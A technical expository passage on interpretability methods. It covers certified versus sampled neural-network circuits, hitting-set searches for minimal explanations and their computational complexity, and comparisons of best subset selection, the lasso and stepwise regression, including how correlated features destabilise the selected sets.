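Closure under mixing is a strong condition. The exclusive-or network doesn't meet it, because v2 and v3 are equal on every input, so no input produces a mixture in which one is 0 and the other is 1. If the replacement values all come from one input, {v1} passes and {v1, v2} fails, even when both ranges contain every input. Allowing arbitrary mixtures would make the test monotone, but {v1} would then fail because v2 and v3 would no longer cancel, and the smallest passing circuit would become {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. In their experiments on minimality, Hadad and colleagues chose ranges that meet the inclusion condition, but they don't report checking for closure.

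### Sampled and certified circuits

Circuit searches usually test circuits on a finite sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compared this approach with the use of a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a continuous range. They joined the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input, so that the verifier could bound the difference between the two outputs. Each search made a single deletion pass, setting removed components to zero, and each circuit had to explain a batch of three inputs.

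On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a circuit passed if its score for the correct digit was within 2 points of the full network's. The sampled search checked this only on the three images. The certified search required a proof that it held for every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.01 from those of one of the three. The verifier then checked the sampled circuits over the same range. The other networks had their own tolerances and ranges.

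| Network | Parts | Sampled: size | Sampled: circuits that hold over the range | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

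All the certified circuits hold over the range, because the search removes a part only when it has a proof that the rest passes. On MNIST, the certified circuits had about three more neurons than the sampled ones and took 2,000 times as much computing time to find. On average, they included 4.1 neurons that the sampled circuits lacked and left out 0.8 that the sampled circuits had.

The low percentages for the sampled circuits show that a circuit which passes on a few inputs can fail on others that look the same to a person. They don't show that the circuits were badly wrong, because even a slight violation counts as a failure. Deletion tends to use up the tolerance, so a circuit can be just inside the limit on the three images and just outside it on a nearly identical one.

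The analyst's settings affected size at least as much as certification did. On MNIST, tightening the tolerance from 2 to 0.5 increased the average certified circuit from 15.8 to 22.0 neurons, and loosening it to 3 reduced the average to 12.3. Widening the range to 0.05 per pixel increased the average to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. The average was 28.1 when the test limited the error in all ten digit scores instead of one, and 12.0 when it required only that the correct digit stay ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin.

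Another experiment kept the inputs fixed and varied the values that replaced the removed neurons' activations. A certified circuit had to pass with any values that those neurons could take on images near the original. On MNIST, certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found by replacing neurons with zeros and 19.2 for circuits found by using average activations. Only 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with average activations passed the certified test.

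The stricter guarantee gave smaller circuits because the replacement values came from near-copies of the same image, so replacing a neuron changed its value very little. Halving the range reduced the average circuit to 11.3 neurons. With a narrow enough range, even an empty circuit would pass, since the replacements would be almost identical to the original activations. A circuit found this way identifies neurons whose response to small changes in one image matters, which is a narrower target than the neurons that recognise the digit.

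### Finding the smallest set

To find the smallest passing set when the test is monotone, researchers look for groups of parts that can't all be missing. Hadad and colleagues call a group a blocking set if every passing circuit must include at least one of its members. With a monotone test, these are exactly the groups whose removal makes the full network fail it.

A hitting set has at least one member from every group in a collection. Every passing circuit must hit all the blocking sets. Conversely, any circuit that hits them all passes. If a circuit fails, the parts outside it form a blocking set, because removing them from the full network leaves the failing circuit. The failing circuit contains none of those parts, so it doesn't hit that set. The smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is therefore the smallest passing circuit.

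The same relation holds for inputs, where a blocking set is a group of features that can change the classification while the others stay fixed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses the function "x1 or (x2 and x3)", with all three inputs at 1, to illustrate the difference between subset-minimal and cardinally minimal explanations. Both {x1} and {x2, x3} guarantee an output of 1, and neither has a part to spare. Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm would find the smaller one without listing every blocking set in advance:

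1. Test the empty set. It fails, because setting x1 and x2 to 0 changes the output. This gives the blocking set {x1, x2}.
2. Find a smallest set that hits {x1, x2}. Both {x1} and {x2} do, so suppose the solver picks {x2}.
3. Test {x2}. It fails, because setting x1 and x3 to 0 changes the output. This gives the blocking set {x1, x3}.
4. Find a smallest set that hits both blocking sets. The only one with a single member is {x1}.
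5. Test {x1}. It passes, so it is a smallest sufficient reason.

The search finds the answer and proves it optimal at the same time. At every step, the current set is as small as any that hits the blocking sets found so far. A sufficient reason has to hit every blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the current set. The current set's size is therefore a lower bound, like the bound from a relaxation in branch and bound.

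Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly. However, the number of blocking sets can grow exponentially.

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, therefore compute bounds on the size of the smallest explanation. One process deletes features, starting with those that a quick heuristic rates least important, and the number left is an upper bound. Another, running in parallel, looks for single features that can change the classification alone, then for pairs that can do so together. Every explanation must include all the single features and at least one member of each pair, which gives a lower bound. If deletion leaves 7 features and the lower bound is 5, the explanation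 is at most 7/5 times the smallest size. Checking a single feature or pair is relatively quick because almost every feature stays fixed. But an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so checking the pairs can still take a long time.

For circuits, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons, skipping any that contained a blocking set they had already found. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three. No circuit can be smaller than the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found, so if that hitting set passes the test, it is a smallest circuit.

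### How much smaller the smallest set is

Hadad and colleagues ran this search on 50 MNIST images. Single-pass deletion never produced a circuit smaller than the lower bound. In some runs its circuit matched the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists if the test is monotone. In some runs the hitting set itself also passed the test. They plot these results but don't give the number of runs in each group, so it's unclear how often deletion was optimal. They left out one run in which the empty circuit passed. Binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits, and the hitting-set search was the slowest.

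The measurements for inputs are more informative. Ignatiev and colleagues computed both kinds of explanation for every example in a range of standard datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The table gives averages for six of these datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Size after deletion | Smallest size | Time for deletion | Time for smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 s | 0.29 s |
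| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 s | 0.41 s |
| cleve (heart disease) | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 s | 5.14 s |
| voting (US Congress) | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 s | 0.25 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 s | 2.89 s |
| spect (heart scans) | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 s | 0.67 s |

Across the nine datasets where both searches finished, the explanations found by deletion were 2% to 32% larger than the smallest ones, and about 13% larger on average. On three more datasets, including the two with the most features, the search for the smallest explanations didn't finish within 30 minutes. It also found none for the MNIST images in an hour, so the averages come from the easier cases.

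Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that the smaller explanations are worth the extra time. That is reasonable if the only aim is a short list, since the difference was usually about one feature. But two explanations of similar size can contain different features, as {a} and {b, c} do, and the table doesn't show whether this happened.

### How hard the problem is

Barceló and colleagues worked out, for three kinds of model, how hard it is to check whether a given set of input features is a sufficient reason and to decide whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists.

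| Model | Checking a given set | Deciding whether a set of at most k exists |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest whose "no" answers are quick to check. Here, a single input that changes the classification proves that a set of features is not sufficient. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. The extra difficulty comes from combining two searches, since each candidate set found in the search for features requires its own search for an input that changes the classification. In best subset selection, by contrast, checking a candidate takes only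 a least-squares fit.

Circuits follow a similar pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits of neurons in multi-layer perceptrons, with the other neurons set to zero. Deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the output on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must reproduce the output on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The paper also shows that the problem for sufficient reasons is hard even with a single hidden layer, so shallow networks are not easier in general.

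Even if a slightly larger circuit is acceptable, under standard assumptions no fast method can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of the smallest circuit's size. Finding a small blocking set, called a necessary circuit, is also NP-hard.

Binary search quickly finds a quasi-minimal circuit for one input. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed record of a popular method by Conmy and colleagues (2023), which removes components one at a time if the effect on behaviour is small. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can reproduce the model's behaviour while including many parts that don't matter. It is still unknown whether a subset-minimal circuit of any size can be found quickly in their setting, where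 the test need not be monotone.

All these results describe worst cases. Best subset selection is also NP-hard, yet solvers have proved optimality with tens of thousands of features. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. For a fixed input, the problem is NP-complete, so analysts can at least translate it into a form that existing solvers accept, which may work well on some networks.

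In practice, certified circuits are limited to small networks. The largest network that Hadad and colleagues searched had 72 components, and certification took about 50 minutes per circuit. Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the architecture behind current language models, remain a major challenge for them.

Without certification, deletion can run on much larger models, because each test needs only ordinary runs of the network on sampled inputs. Even the search for blocking sets might be feasible over whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which form about 633,000 groups of up to three, but its 32,491 edges form nearly six trillion. However, the resulting hitting set gives a valid lower bound only if the test is monotone, which is usually not guaranteed when the test replaces components with zeros or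 averages on sampled prompts.

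## Exact and heuristic search compared on simulated data

In a simulation, researchers know which features are relevant because they generate the target themselves. They usually draw the features at random, give a few of them nonzero coefficients and add noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the predictable part of the target divided by the variance of the noise. The highest R² any method can achieve is SNR/(1 + SNR), which is 0.5 at an SNR of 1 and 0.86 at an SNR of 6.

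Bertsimas and colleagues used simulations like this to compare their exact solver with other methods. With 500 examples and 100 features, 10 of them relevant, best subset selection predicted better than the lasso, and stepwise selection did worst. The lasso also kept many irrelevant features, and it selected more features as the correlation between them increased. On wide data, with 30 to 50 examples and at least 1,000 features, best subset selection again gave the sparsest models, though the lasso predicted slightly better at low signal-to-noise ratios in two of the four designs.

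The result for stepwise selection was odd, since greedy search often finds a set that fits nearly as well as the best one.

### A wider range of noise

Hastie and colleagues suspected that the simulations had too little noise. They reported that the SNRs ranged from about 2 to 10, while in their experience an R² of 0.5 is rare for noisy observational data and 0.2 is more typical. They repeated the comparison at ten SNRs from 0.05 to 6, with four problem sizes and correlations of 0, 0.35 or 0.7 between neighbouring features. They also varied the pattern of coefficients, including one pattern in which every feature had at least a tiny effect. For each method, they chose the k or penalty that predicted best on a separate validation set as large as the training set.

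The table gives the SNR above which best subset selection predicted better than the lasso, for a correlation of 0.35 and equal coefficients on the relevant features. The times are for one full run over all set sizes, up to 10 in the first row and up to 50 in the others.

| Examples | Features (relevant) | Crossover SNR | Best subset | Forward stepwise | Lasso | Sizes proven optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
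| 100 | 10 (5) | about 1.22 | 3.4 s | 0.006 s | 0.002 s | all |
| 500 | 100 (5) | about 0.42 | 120 min | 0.8 s | 0.009 s | 17.55 of 50 |
| 50 | 1,000 (5) | no clear crossover | 126 min | 0.14 s | 0.011 s | 1.61 of 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 (10) | no clear crossover | 144 min | 0.28 s | 0.019 s | 1.61 of 50 |

Best subset selection and forward stepwise predicted about equally well throughout. The lasso predicted better than both at low SNRs and worse at high ones. It usually fell behind at a higher SNR when the features were more correlated, but with 1,000 features it often stayed ahead at every SNR tested.

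A small example shows why noise favours the lasso. Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 1 and the data give an estimate with a standard error of 1. Best subset selection can only keep the estimate or drop it, and either choice has an expected squared error of 1. Halving the estimate gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.5. When noise is low, the estimate is already accurate and halving it increases the error.

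The relaxed lasso, which partly undoes the lasso's shrinkage, was the best method overall. It predicted about as well as the lasso at low SNRs and about as well as best subset selection at high SNRs. It also selected far fewer features than the lasso. Tuning the lasso for prediction on validation data leads to a light penalty, because a heavy one would shrink the important coefficients too much, but a light penalty also lets in irrelevant features. The relaxed lasso can use a heavy penalty to choose the features and then undo some of the shrinkage in their coefficients.

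All four methods explained similar shares of the variance, so Hastie and colleagues recommended the ones that are easy to compute. This advice is sensible for prediction, but an analyst who wants to know which neurons matter needs a different comparison.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Much of the disagreement about stepwise selection came from how each team chose the number of features. The 2016 paper describes tuning every method on held-out data, but Mazumder (2020), a co-author, confirmed in *Discussion of “Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?”* that stepwise had used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) instead. AIC adds a penalty of 2 per feature to a measure of misfit, so stepwise keeps adding features while each one lowers the misfit by more than 2. An irrelevant feature does this by chance about 16% of the time. If 90 irrelevant features are uncorrelated, about 14 would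 pass, more than the number of relevant features in that simulation. George (2020) points out in *Modern Variable Selection in Action* that the major differences between stepwise and best subset selection disappeared once both used validation data.

The solver's time limit may have hurt best subset selection in the later study. Hastie and colleagues allowed three minutes per set size, because even then a full run of one problem size took up to a month of computing. Bertsimas and colleagues had allowed 15 minutes with 100 features and 66 minutes with 1,000 or more. On the wide problems, the solver proved its answer optimal within three minutes for an average of only 1.61 set sizes, including the trivial case of one feature. It may have found other optimal sets without proving them optimal, but Mazumder had warned that three minutes might be too short for problems this wide.

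The figures above come from the manuscript. For the published version, Hastie and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 minutes, and their conclusions were slightly more favourable to exact search. They reported that best subset selection beat forward stepwise in some cases with high SNRs, and that the relaxed lasso did "nearly as well" as best subset selection there. The extra computing time is a plausible reason for the change.

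### How noisy are real problems?

*Statistical Science* (2020) published the study alongside a companion paper by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, with four commentaries and a rejoinder from each team. Mazumder's commentary disputed how rare high SNRs are, saying that models in marketing and retail often explain 70–90% of the variance. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2020), in *Rejoinder*, accepted that such problems exist, but replied that in many of them, such as image classification, analysts would rarely use a linear model. This reply applies less to sparse probes, where analysts choose a linear model so that they can read off the features.

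Both sides agreed that the SNR alone doesn't measure how hard a problem is. With 200 examples and 100 features, the lasso reaches an R² of about 0.84 at an SNR of 6. Mazumder notes that the same SNR gives an R² of about 0.02 with 20 examples and 1,000 features.

### Adding shrinkage to subset selection

If best subset selection does badly in noise because it doesn't shrink its coefficients, an obvious remedy is to make it shrink them. Mazumder recommends

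minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖_q over β, subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ k

where q is 1 for a lasso penalty and 2 for a ridge penalty. The limit k controls how many features enter, and λ controls how much their coefficients shrink. When the data have little noise, tuning can set λ near zero, which gives ordinary best subset selection.

In the experiments Mazumder describes, subset selection with a ridge penalty predicted better than the relaxed lasso. At very low SNRs, ridge regression alone predicted best, but it keeps every feature, and subset selection with the penalty came very close using far fewer. The next table compares this method with the lasso on three large datasets, using L0Learn, the software Hazimeh and Mazumder built for their fast heuristic search.

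| Dataset | Candidate features | Lasso: features kept | Lasso: test error | Subset with ridge: features kept | Subset with ridge: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000,000 | 185 | 4.55 | 11 | 4.64 |
| Amazon reviews | 175,000 | 256 | 0.0511 | 37 | 0.0518 |
| US Census | 56,000 | 222 | 61.3 | 15 | 60.7 |

L0Learn was also faster than the lasso software on all three, taking 17 to 32 seconds compared with 23 to 49. It doesn't prove that its sets are optimal, so these results support the combined objective more than they support exact search. Mazumder acknowledges that the relaxed lasso might also have produced shorter lists than the lasso.

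Shrinkage can improve the choice of features as well as the predictions. Sarwar, Sauk and Sahinidis (2020), in *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies*, tested several methods on problems with 10,000 features, 50 of them relevant, at an SNR of 1. With few examples, subset methods with shrinkage selected features better than forward stepwise and subset selection without shrinkage. With enough examples, all of these methods selected features about equally well, but those without shrinkage still predicted worse.

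Exact search with a ridge penalty remained slow. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys had reported times within one or two orders of magnitude of the lasso's. Sarwar and colleagues objected that this seemed to compare one subset problem with a whole path of lasso solutions. They added that an analyst who doesn't know the right k or ridge weight might have to solve a thousand subset problems, which they expected to take more than eight hours. In their rejoinder, Hastie and colleagues put the difference at three or four orders of magnitude. Solvers have improved a lot since then, but the total time is still the time for one problem multiplied by the number of settings to try.

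### Which methods find the right features

A model can predict well with the wrong features, since a close substitute may predict almost as well as the right one. In their manuscript, Hastie and colleagues measured prediction and warned that measuring recovery of the right features might give different results. In the published version they added an F-score, which combines precision (the share of selected features that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant features that the method selects). According to George, the F-scores followed the same broad pattern as the prediction results, with the lasso ahead at low SNRs and best subset selection ahead at high ones. The exception was a group of problems where best subset selection was ahead throughout; in these, the conditions the lasso needs for consistent selection seemed to fail.

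In *A Look at Robustness and Stability of ℓ1- versus ℓ0-Regularization*, Chen, Taeb and Bühlmann (2020) counted how often best subset selection and the lasso selected each feature across 100 simulated datasets, each with 100 examples and 30 features, 5 of them relevant. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 2, best subset selection separated the relevant features from the rest more reliably than the lasso. At an SNR of 0.1, both methods did poorly, but the lasso selected the relevant features much more often. When Hastie and colleagues repeated the test with the relaxed lasso, it selected far fewer irrelevant features than the lasso did and kept the lasso's advantage over best subset selection at the low SNR.

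The companion paper by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys was more favourable to subset selection. They used up to 20,000 features and increased the number of examples until the methods either found the right set or stopped improving. When they gave every method the right k, the elastic net found the fewest relevant features. Sarwar and colleagues argue that fixing k this way exaggerates the weakness of lasso-type methods, which usually need to select more features. When cross-validation chose the number of features, the elastic net found more of the relevant ones than the other methods, but it also had the highest share of irrelevant ones. George notes that on problems that violated the lasso's conditions, as the running example does, the elastic net never found all the relevant features, however many examples it had. The other methods eventually did, except at the lowest SNR.

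A larger study of recovery reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Variable selection in linear regression models*, Hanke, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) simulated 270 scenarios 100 times each, all with 10 relevant features. They gave each method the setting with the highest F-score. An analyst couldn't do this with real data, but it separates the quality of the search from the choice of k. Best subset selection was reliably ahead only when the SNR was high and the features were almost uncorrelated. Forward stepwise scored nearly the same as best subset selection.

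Best subset selection failed most clearly on data with 1,000 examples and 100 features in ten blocks of ten. Features in the same block had a correlation of 0.7, the ten relevant features made up one block, and the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.42. Best subset selection found at most five or six of the relevant features, even when it could select more than ten. Raising the time limit to an hour produced more proofs of optimality but did not improve the F-scores, and the solutions proven optimal were no better than the unproven ones. An elastic net with a mostly ridge penalty selected exactly the ten relevant features in every run.

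A rough calculation explains this. With nine relevant features already in the set, the tenth adds little, because the others carry most of its information. Its coefficient would typically be about 1.4 times its standard error. The largest such ratio among the 90 irrelevant features is typically about 2.7, so adding that feature lowers the squared error more, and best subset selection selects it instead.

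The design also suits the elastic net very well. Each relevant feature has a correlation of about 0.46 with the target, while the irrelevant ones have correlations near zero (±0.03), so ranking the features by their individual correlations would have found all ten. When Hanke and colleagues put one relevant feature in each block, best subset selection and forward stepwise did slightly better than the lasso and the elastic net at most SNRs. The companion paper scattered the relevant features at random among thousands, so few of them were strongly correlated with each other, and the two studies therefore contradict each other less than they appear to.

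Hanke and colleagues also simulated targets from real gene measurements, choosing relevant genes that were correlated with one another. With 1,000 genes and 100 examples, the average F-score of best subset selection stayed below 0.5 even at an SNR of 3.52, whereas the mostly-ridge elastic net passed 0.5 at an SNR of 0.42. With 100 genes and 594 examples, every method did very well once the SNR reached 1.22.

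How an analyst chooses the number of features can matter as much as how they search for them. In a simulation with few candidate features, *What is in the model?* (2025) compares the lasso under different rules for choosing the penalty. With cross-validation, at least 30% of the features the lasso selected were irrelevant, and more data didn't help. With AIC, this share fell to about 10% as the data grew. With stepwise selection, it fell to about 3%, but in small samples this method mostly selected no features.

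### When the target is almost noise-free

A trained network usually computes the same output from the same activations, so an analyst explaining that output faces no random noise. Hastie and colleagues note that without noise there is no trade-off between bias and variance, so shrinkage has no benefit if the output is also an exact combination of a few features. In that case, the lasso is only a faster way to look for the sparsest exact solution, and it can miss that solution.

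But a formula with k features rarely reproduces a network's output exactly. It leaves out nonlinear effects and the small contributions of many other features. This remainder affects the search much like noise. If the best k features explain 90% of the variance, the effective SNR is 9, which is high but finite. The best set may also fit only slightly better than the others, with no single correct set to recover. Some targets are also noisy in the ordinary sense. For example, Gao and colleagues' hallucination neurons predict only imperfectly whether an answer is true.

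In the experiments that Mazumder describes, all the methods predicted about equally well at very high SNRs and differed mainly in which features they selected. Subset selection recovered the full set of true features more often than forward stepwise did, while the lasso and the relaxed lasso, tuned for prediction, failed to recover it. An analyst therefore can't confirm that a list of neurons is correct by showing that it predicts well.

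The SNR needed for full recovery also depends on how the features are correlated. It was about 6 when the correlation was 0.5 between neighbouring features and faded with distance. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.4, it was about 100, which corresponds to an R² of 0.99. Most of Cavus and colleagues' hallucination neurons had substitutes correlated with them more strongly than 0.4, so a probe that explains 90% of the variance could still select the wrong neurons.

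More examples can make up for a low SNR. In the block design above, ten times as many examples would raise the tenth feature's coefficient from 1.4 to 4.4 standard errors, well above the largest value expected by chance among the irrelevant features. The analyst can get those examples by running the model on more inputs, but if the target is something like truthfulness rather than the model's own output, each example also needs a reliable label.

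## How correlated features make the chosen set unstable

An exact search can select different features when the analyst runs it on a second batch of data, even if both sets predict equally well. This happens when several features carry nearly the same information, so random differences between the samples determine which of them the search selects.

### The variance inflation factor

Multicollinearity means that some features are nearly linear combinations of others, which can happen even when no two features are highly correlated. In the running example, x3 has a correlation of only 0.6 with each of x1 and x2, but x1 and x2 together explain 72% of its variance.

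The usual measure is the variance inflation factor. To compute it for feature j, regress that feature on all the others, take the R² of the fit, and calculate

VIF_j = 1/(1 − R_j²)

The factor is 1 for a feature unrelated to the rest and grows without limit as R² approaches 1. For two features with a correlation of 0.99, R² is 0.98 and the factor is about 50. In the running example it is 3.6 for x3 and 2.3 for each of the others.

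The name refers to the variance of least-squares coefficients. If every feature has a variance of 1, then

variance of coefficient j = (σ²/n) × VIF_j

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples. A factor of 50 makes the standard error about seven times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features, and the analyst would need 50 times as many examples to make up for it.

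Statisticians often treat a variance inflation factor above 10 as severe. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found far larger factors in a dataset of 21,263 superconducting materials, each described by 81 features of its chemical composition. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had a factor of around 10,000. It also had one of the largest weights in the regression, so an analyst reading the weights would have called it one of the most important features, even though the other features reproduce it almost exactly.

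The factor is a poor guide to whether a search will find the right features. Every factor in the running example is below 4, yet forward stepwise and the lasso both fail on it. Irrelevant features that are near-copies of each other can have huge factors without making the search fail. When there are at least as many features as examples, the other features usually fit each one perfectly, so every factor is infinite. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so this would usually happen with any dataset of up to 348,160 examples.

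### How often the wrong twin wins

A small calculation gives the probability of selecting the wrong feature from a correlated pair. Let the target be

y = βx1 + noise

where β is positive and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. A second feature, x2, has a correlation of ρ with x1 but plays no part in producing y. Both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, and they stay fixed, so only the noise changes from one sample to the next.

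At k = 1, the search picks the feature with the larger covariance with y. For x1 this is β plus the average of x1 × noise, and for x2 it is ρβ plus the average of x2 × noise. So x2 wins if

average of (x2 − x1) × noise > β(1 − ρ)

The mean square of x2 − x1 is 2(1 − ρ), so the left-hand side has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). Dividing the right-hand side by this gives

P(wrong twin) = Φ(−(β/σ)√(n(1 − ρ)/2))

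where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (This ignores the negligible chance that both covariances come out negative.) As ρ approaches 1, the advantage of x1 shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, but the random difference shrinks only with its square root, so eventually chance decides.

The table uses β = σ, so the true R² of x1 is 0.5. Each column except the last assumes either 200 examples or an unlimited number, as marked.

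| Correlation | Wrong twin (n = 200) | Two samples disagree (n = 200) | True R² of the wrong twin | Examples needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.405 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 16% | 27% | 0.490 | 541 |
| 0.999 | 38% | 47% | 0.499 | 5,412 |

Exact search doesn't improve these figures, because when there is only one feature to choose, exact search, forward stepwise, OMP and simple ranking all use the same rule. The lasso path also starts with that feature.

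When β = σ, the same formula gives almost no errors at a correlation of 0.7, but a feature on a long list usually has a much weaker effect. If β is 0.2σ, so that the feature explains about 4% of the variance, the error rate with 200 examples is 14% at a correlation of 0.7 and 26% at 0.9. Such errors may still matter for Cavus and colleagues' hallucination neurons, most of which had substitutes correlated with them at just over 0.7 or more. Extra substitutes also make errors more likely. With β = σ and two near-copies at 0.99 instead of one, selection picks a copy over x1 about 25% of the time.

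These errors add up over a whole list. Suppose every feature on the list has one twin, and the search picks the wrong one with probability p, independently each time. Two lists then differ in a share q = 2p(1 − p) of their entries, and their Jaccard overlap is about (1 − q)/(1 + q). At p = 1/2, the overlap is one third. Cavus and colleagues' lowest average overlap, 0.45, corresponds to p of about 25%. The match is rough, because their resamples shared data and their lists varied in length, but substitution between twins is enough to produce an overlap that low.

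The number of equivalent lists also doubles with each additional pair of substitutes. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes two pairs, from which an analyst can build four equivalent models by taking one feature from each pair. Cavus and colleagues found close substitutes for 19 neurons, and 19 such pairs would give 524,288 equivalent models.

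One feature can substitute for another even when the relationship between them isn't linear. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated a target from three features, one of which was roughly the square of a fourth. They then fitted models that add up a learned curve for each feature. Using the three correct features gave a test error of 0.528. Replacing the squared feature with the fourth feature gave 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

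### What each search does with near-copies

This example uses two samples of data and two features, x1 and x2, with a correlation of 0.99. In sample A, x1 has a covariance of 0.51 with the target and x2 has 0.50. In sample B, x1 has 0.50 and x2 has 0.51. Both samples would be typical for 200 examples, a true coefficient of 0.5 on x1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the coefficients of x1 and x2. The lasso here minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1‖β‖₁, and the elastic net adds 0.05‖β‖².

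| Method | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Best subset or forward stepwise, k = 1 | 0.51 and 0 | 0 and 0.51 |
| Lasso | 0.41 and 0 | 0 and 0.41 |
| Elastic net | 0.24 and 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.24 |
| Least squares on both | 0.75 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.75 |

The set chosen by best subset selection changes abruptly, since each feature is either in or out. The change can be larger when k is larger, because the best set may replace several features at once. Changing k can also change the set abruptly. In the running example, the best sets at k = 1 and k = 2 share no features.

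Greedy search has another source of instability that exact search avoids. If the running example's target is x1 + cx2, forward stepwise switches its first choice from x1 to x3 as c rises above 2/3, and its R² at k = 2 drops from 1 to about 0.87. Exact search returns {x1, x2} on both sides of that threshold, because no other pair fits the target nearly as well.

The lasso also switches between the two features, while the elastic net's coefficients change only modestly and both features stay selected. If the analyst keeps only the feature with the largest elastic net coefficient, the choice again switches between x1 and x2.

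### Large weights that cancel

In the table, least squares on both features gives one a negative weight, although both have positive covariance with the target. The sum of the two weights is the sum of these covariances divided by 1 + ρ, or 1.01/1.99 = 0.51. The difference between the weights is the difference between the covariances divided by 1 − ρ, or 0.01/0.01 = 1. The data determine the sum well, but dividing by 0.01 magnifies a small difference between the covariances into a large positive weight on one feature and a negative weight on the other.

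Sharma and colleagues show that the same thing happens in real data. They refitted a linear regression on 500 bootstrap samples of the superconductor data, each with 810 examples, or ten per feature. The weights varied between samples by at least their own average size. With 20 times as many examples, this variation shrank, as expected, and the model fit well (R² of 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on the test data). But the average weights hardly changed, and many features with similar meanings still had weights of opposite sign. For instance, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs.

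More data therefore made these weights reproducible but no easier to interpret. This is a problem for any method that ranks features by coefficient size. Backward elimination avoids this problem because it divides each squared coefficient by a quantity proportional to the variance inflation factor. In sample A, it calculates that dropping x2 would raise the mean squared error by only 0.001, even though x2 has a weight of −0.25.

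A ridge penalty also shrinks the weights that cancel. With ridge strength α, a generalised version of the variance inflation factor is an average of terms λ/(λ + α)², where the λ are eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix. Each term peaks at 1/(4α), when λ = α, so no factor can exceed that value. Setting α to 0.025 keeps every factor at or below 10. In seven datasets, some from outside physics, the largest factor was close to 1/(4α) over a wide range of α. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of ridge weights can change a great deal with α while the predictions stay almost the same. An analyst who picks α for predictive accuracy therefore has little reason to trust the resulting pattern of weights.

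### When best subset selection tolerates correlation

Best subset selection can't separate near-perfect twins, but it copes with other kinds of correlation that defeat the lasso. Guo, Zhu and Fan (2020), in *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence*, explain this with a quantity they call the identifiability margin. Consider every wrong set S of the right size. Measure how much variance of the true signal S fails to reproduce, and divide by the number of wrong features in S. The margin τ is the smallest value over all such sets. Best subset selection finds the right set with high probability if

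τ ≥ C σ² log(p)/n

where p is the number of candidate features and C is a constant above 16. They also prove a near-converse. If there is a right feature that each outsider could replace at a cost well below σ² log(p)/n, best subset selection will probably miss the right set, provided that many of the outsiders are not too similar to one another.

In the running example, the margin τ is 0.44, the variance that {x1, x3} or {x2, x3} leaves unexplained. This is large, even though the example violates the irrepresentable condition that the lasso needs. For the twins, the margin is β²(1 − ρ²), or only 0.02β² at a correlation of 0.99. When ρ is close to 1, the twin formula is approximately Φ(−√(nτ)/(2σ)), so the error rate depends on the same margin.

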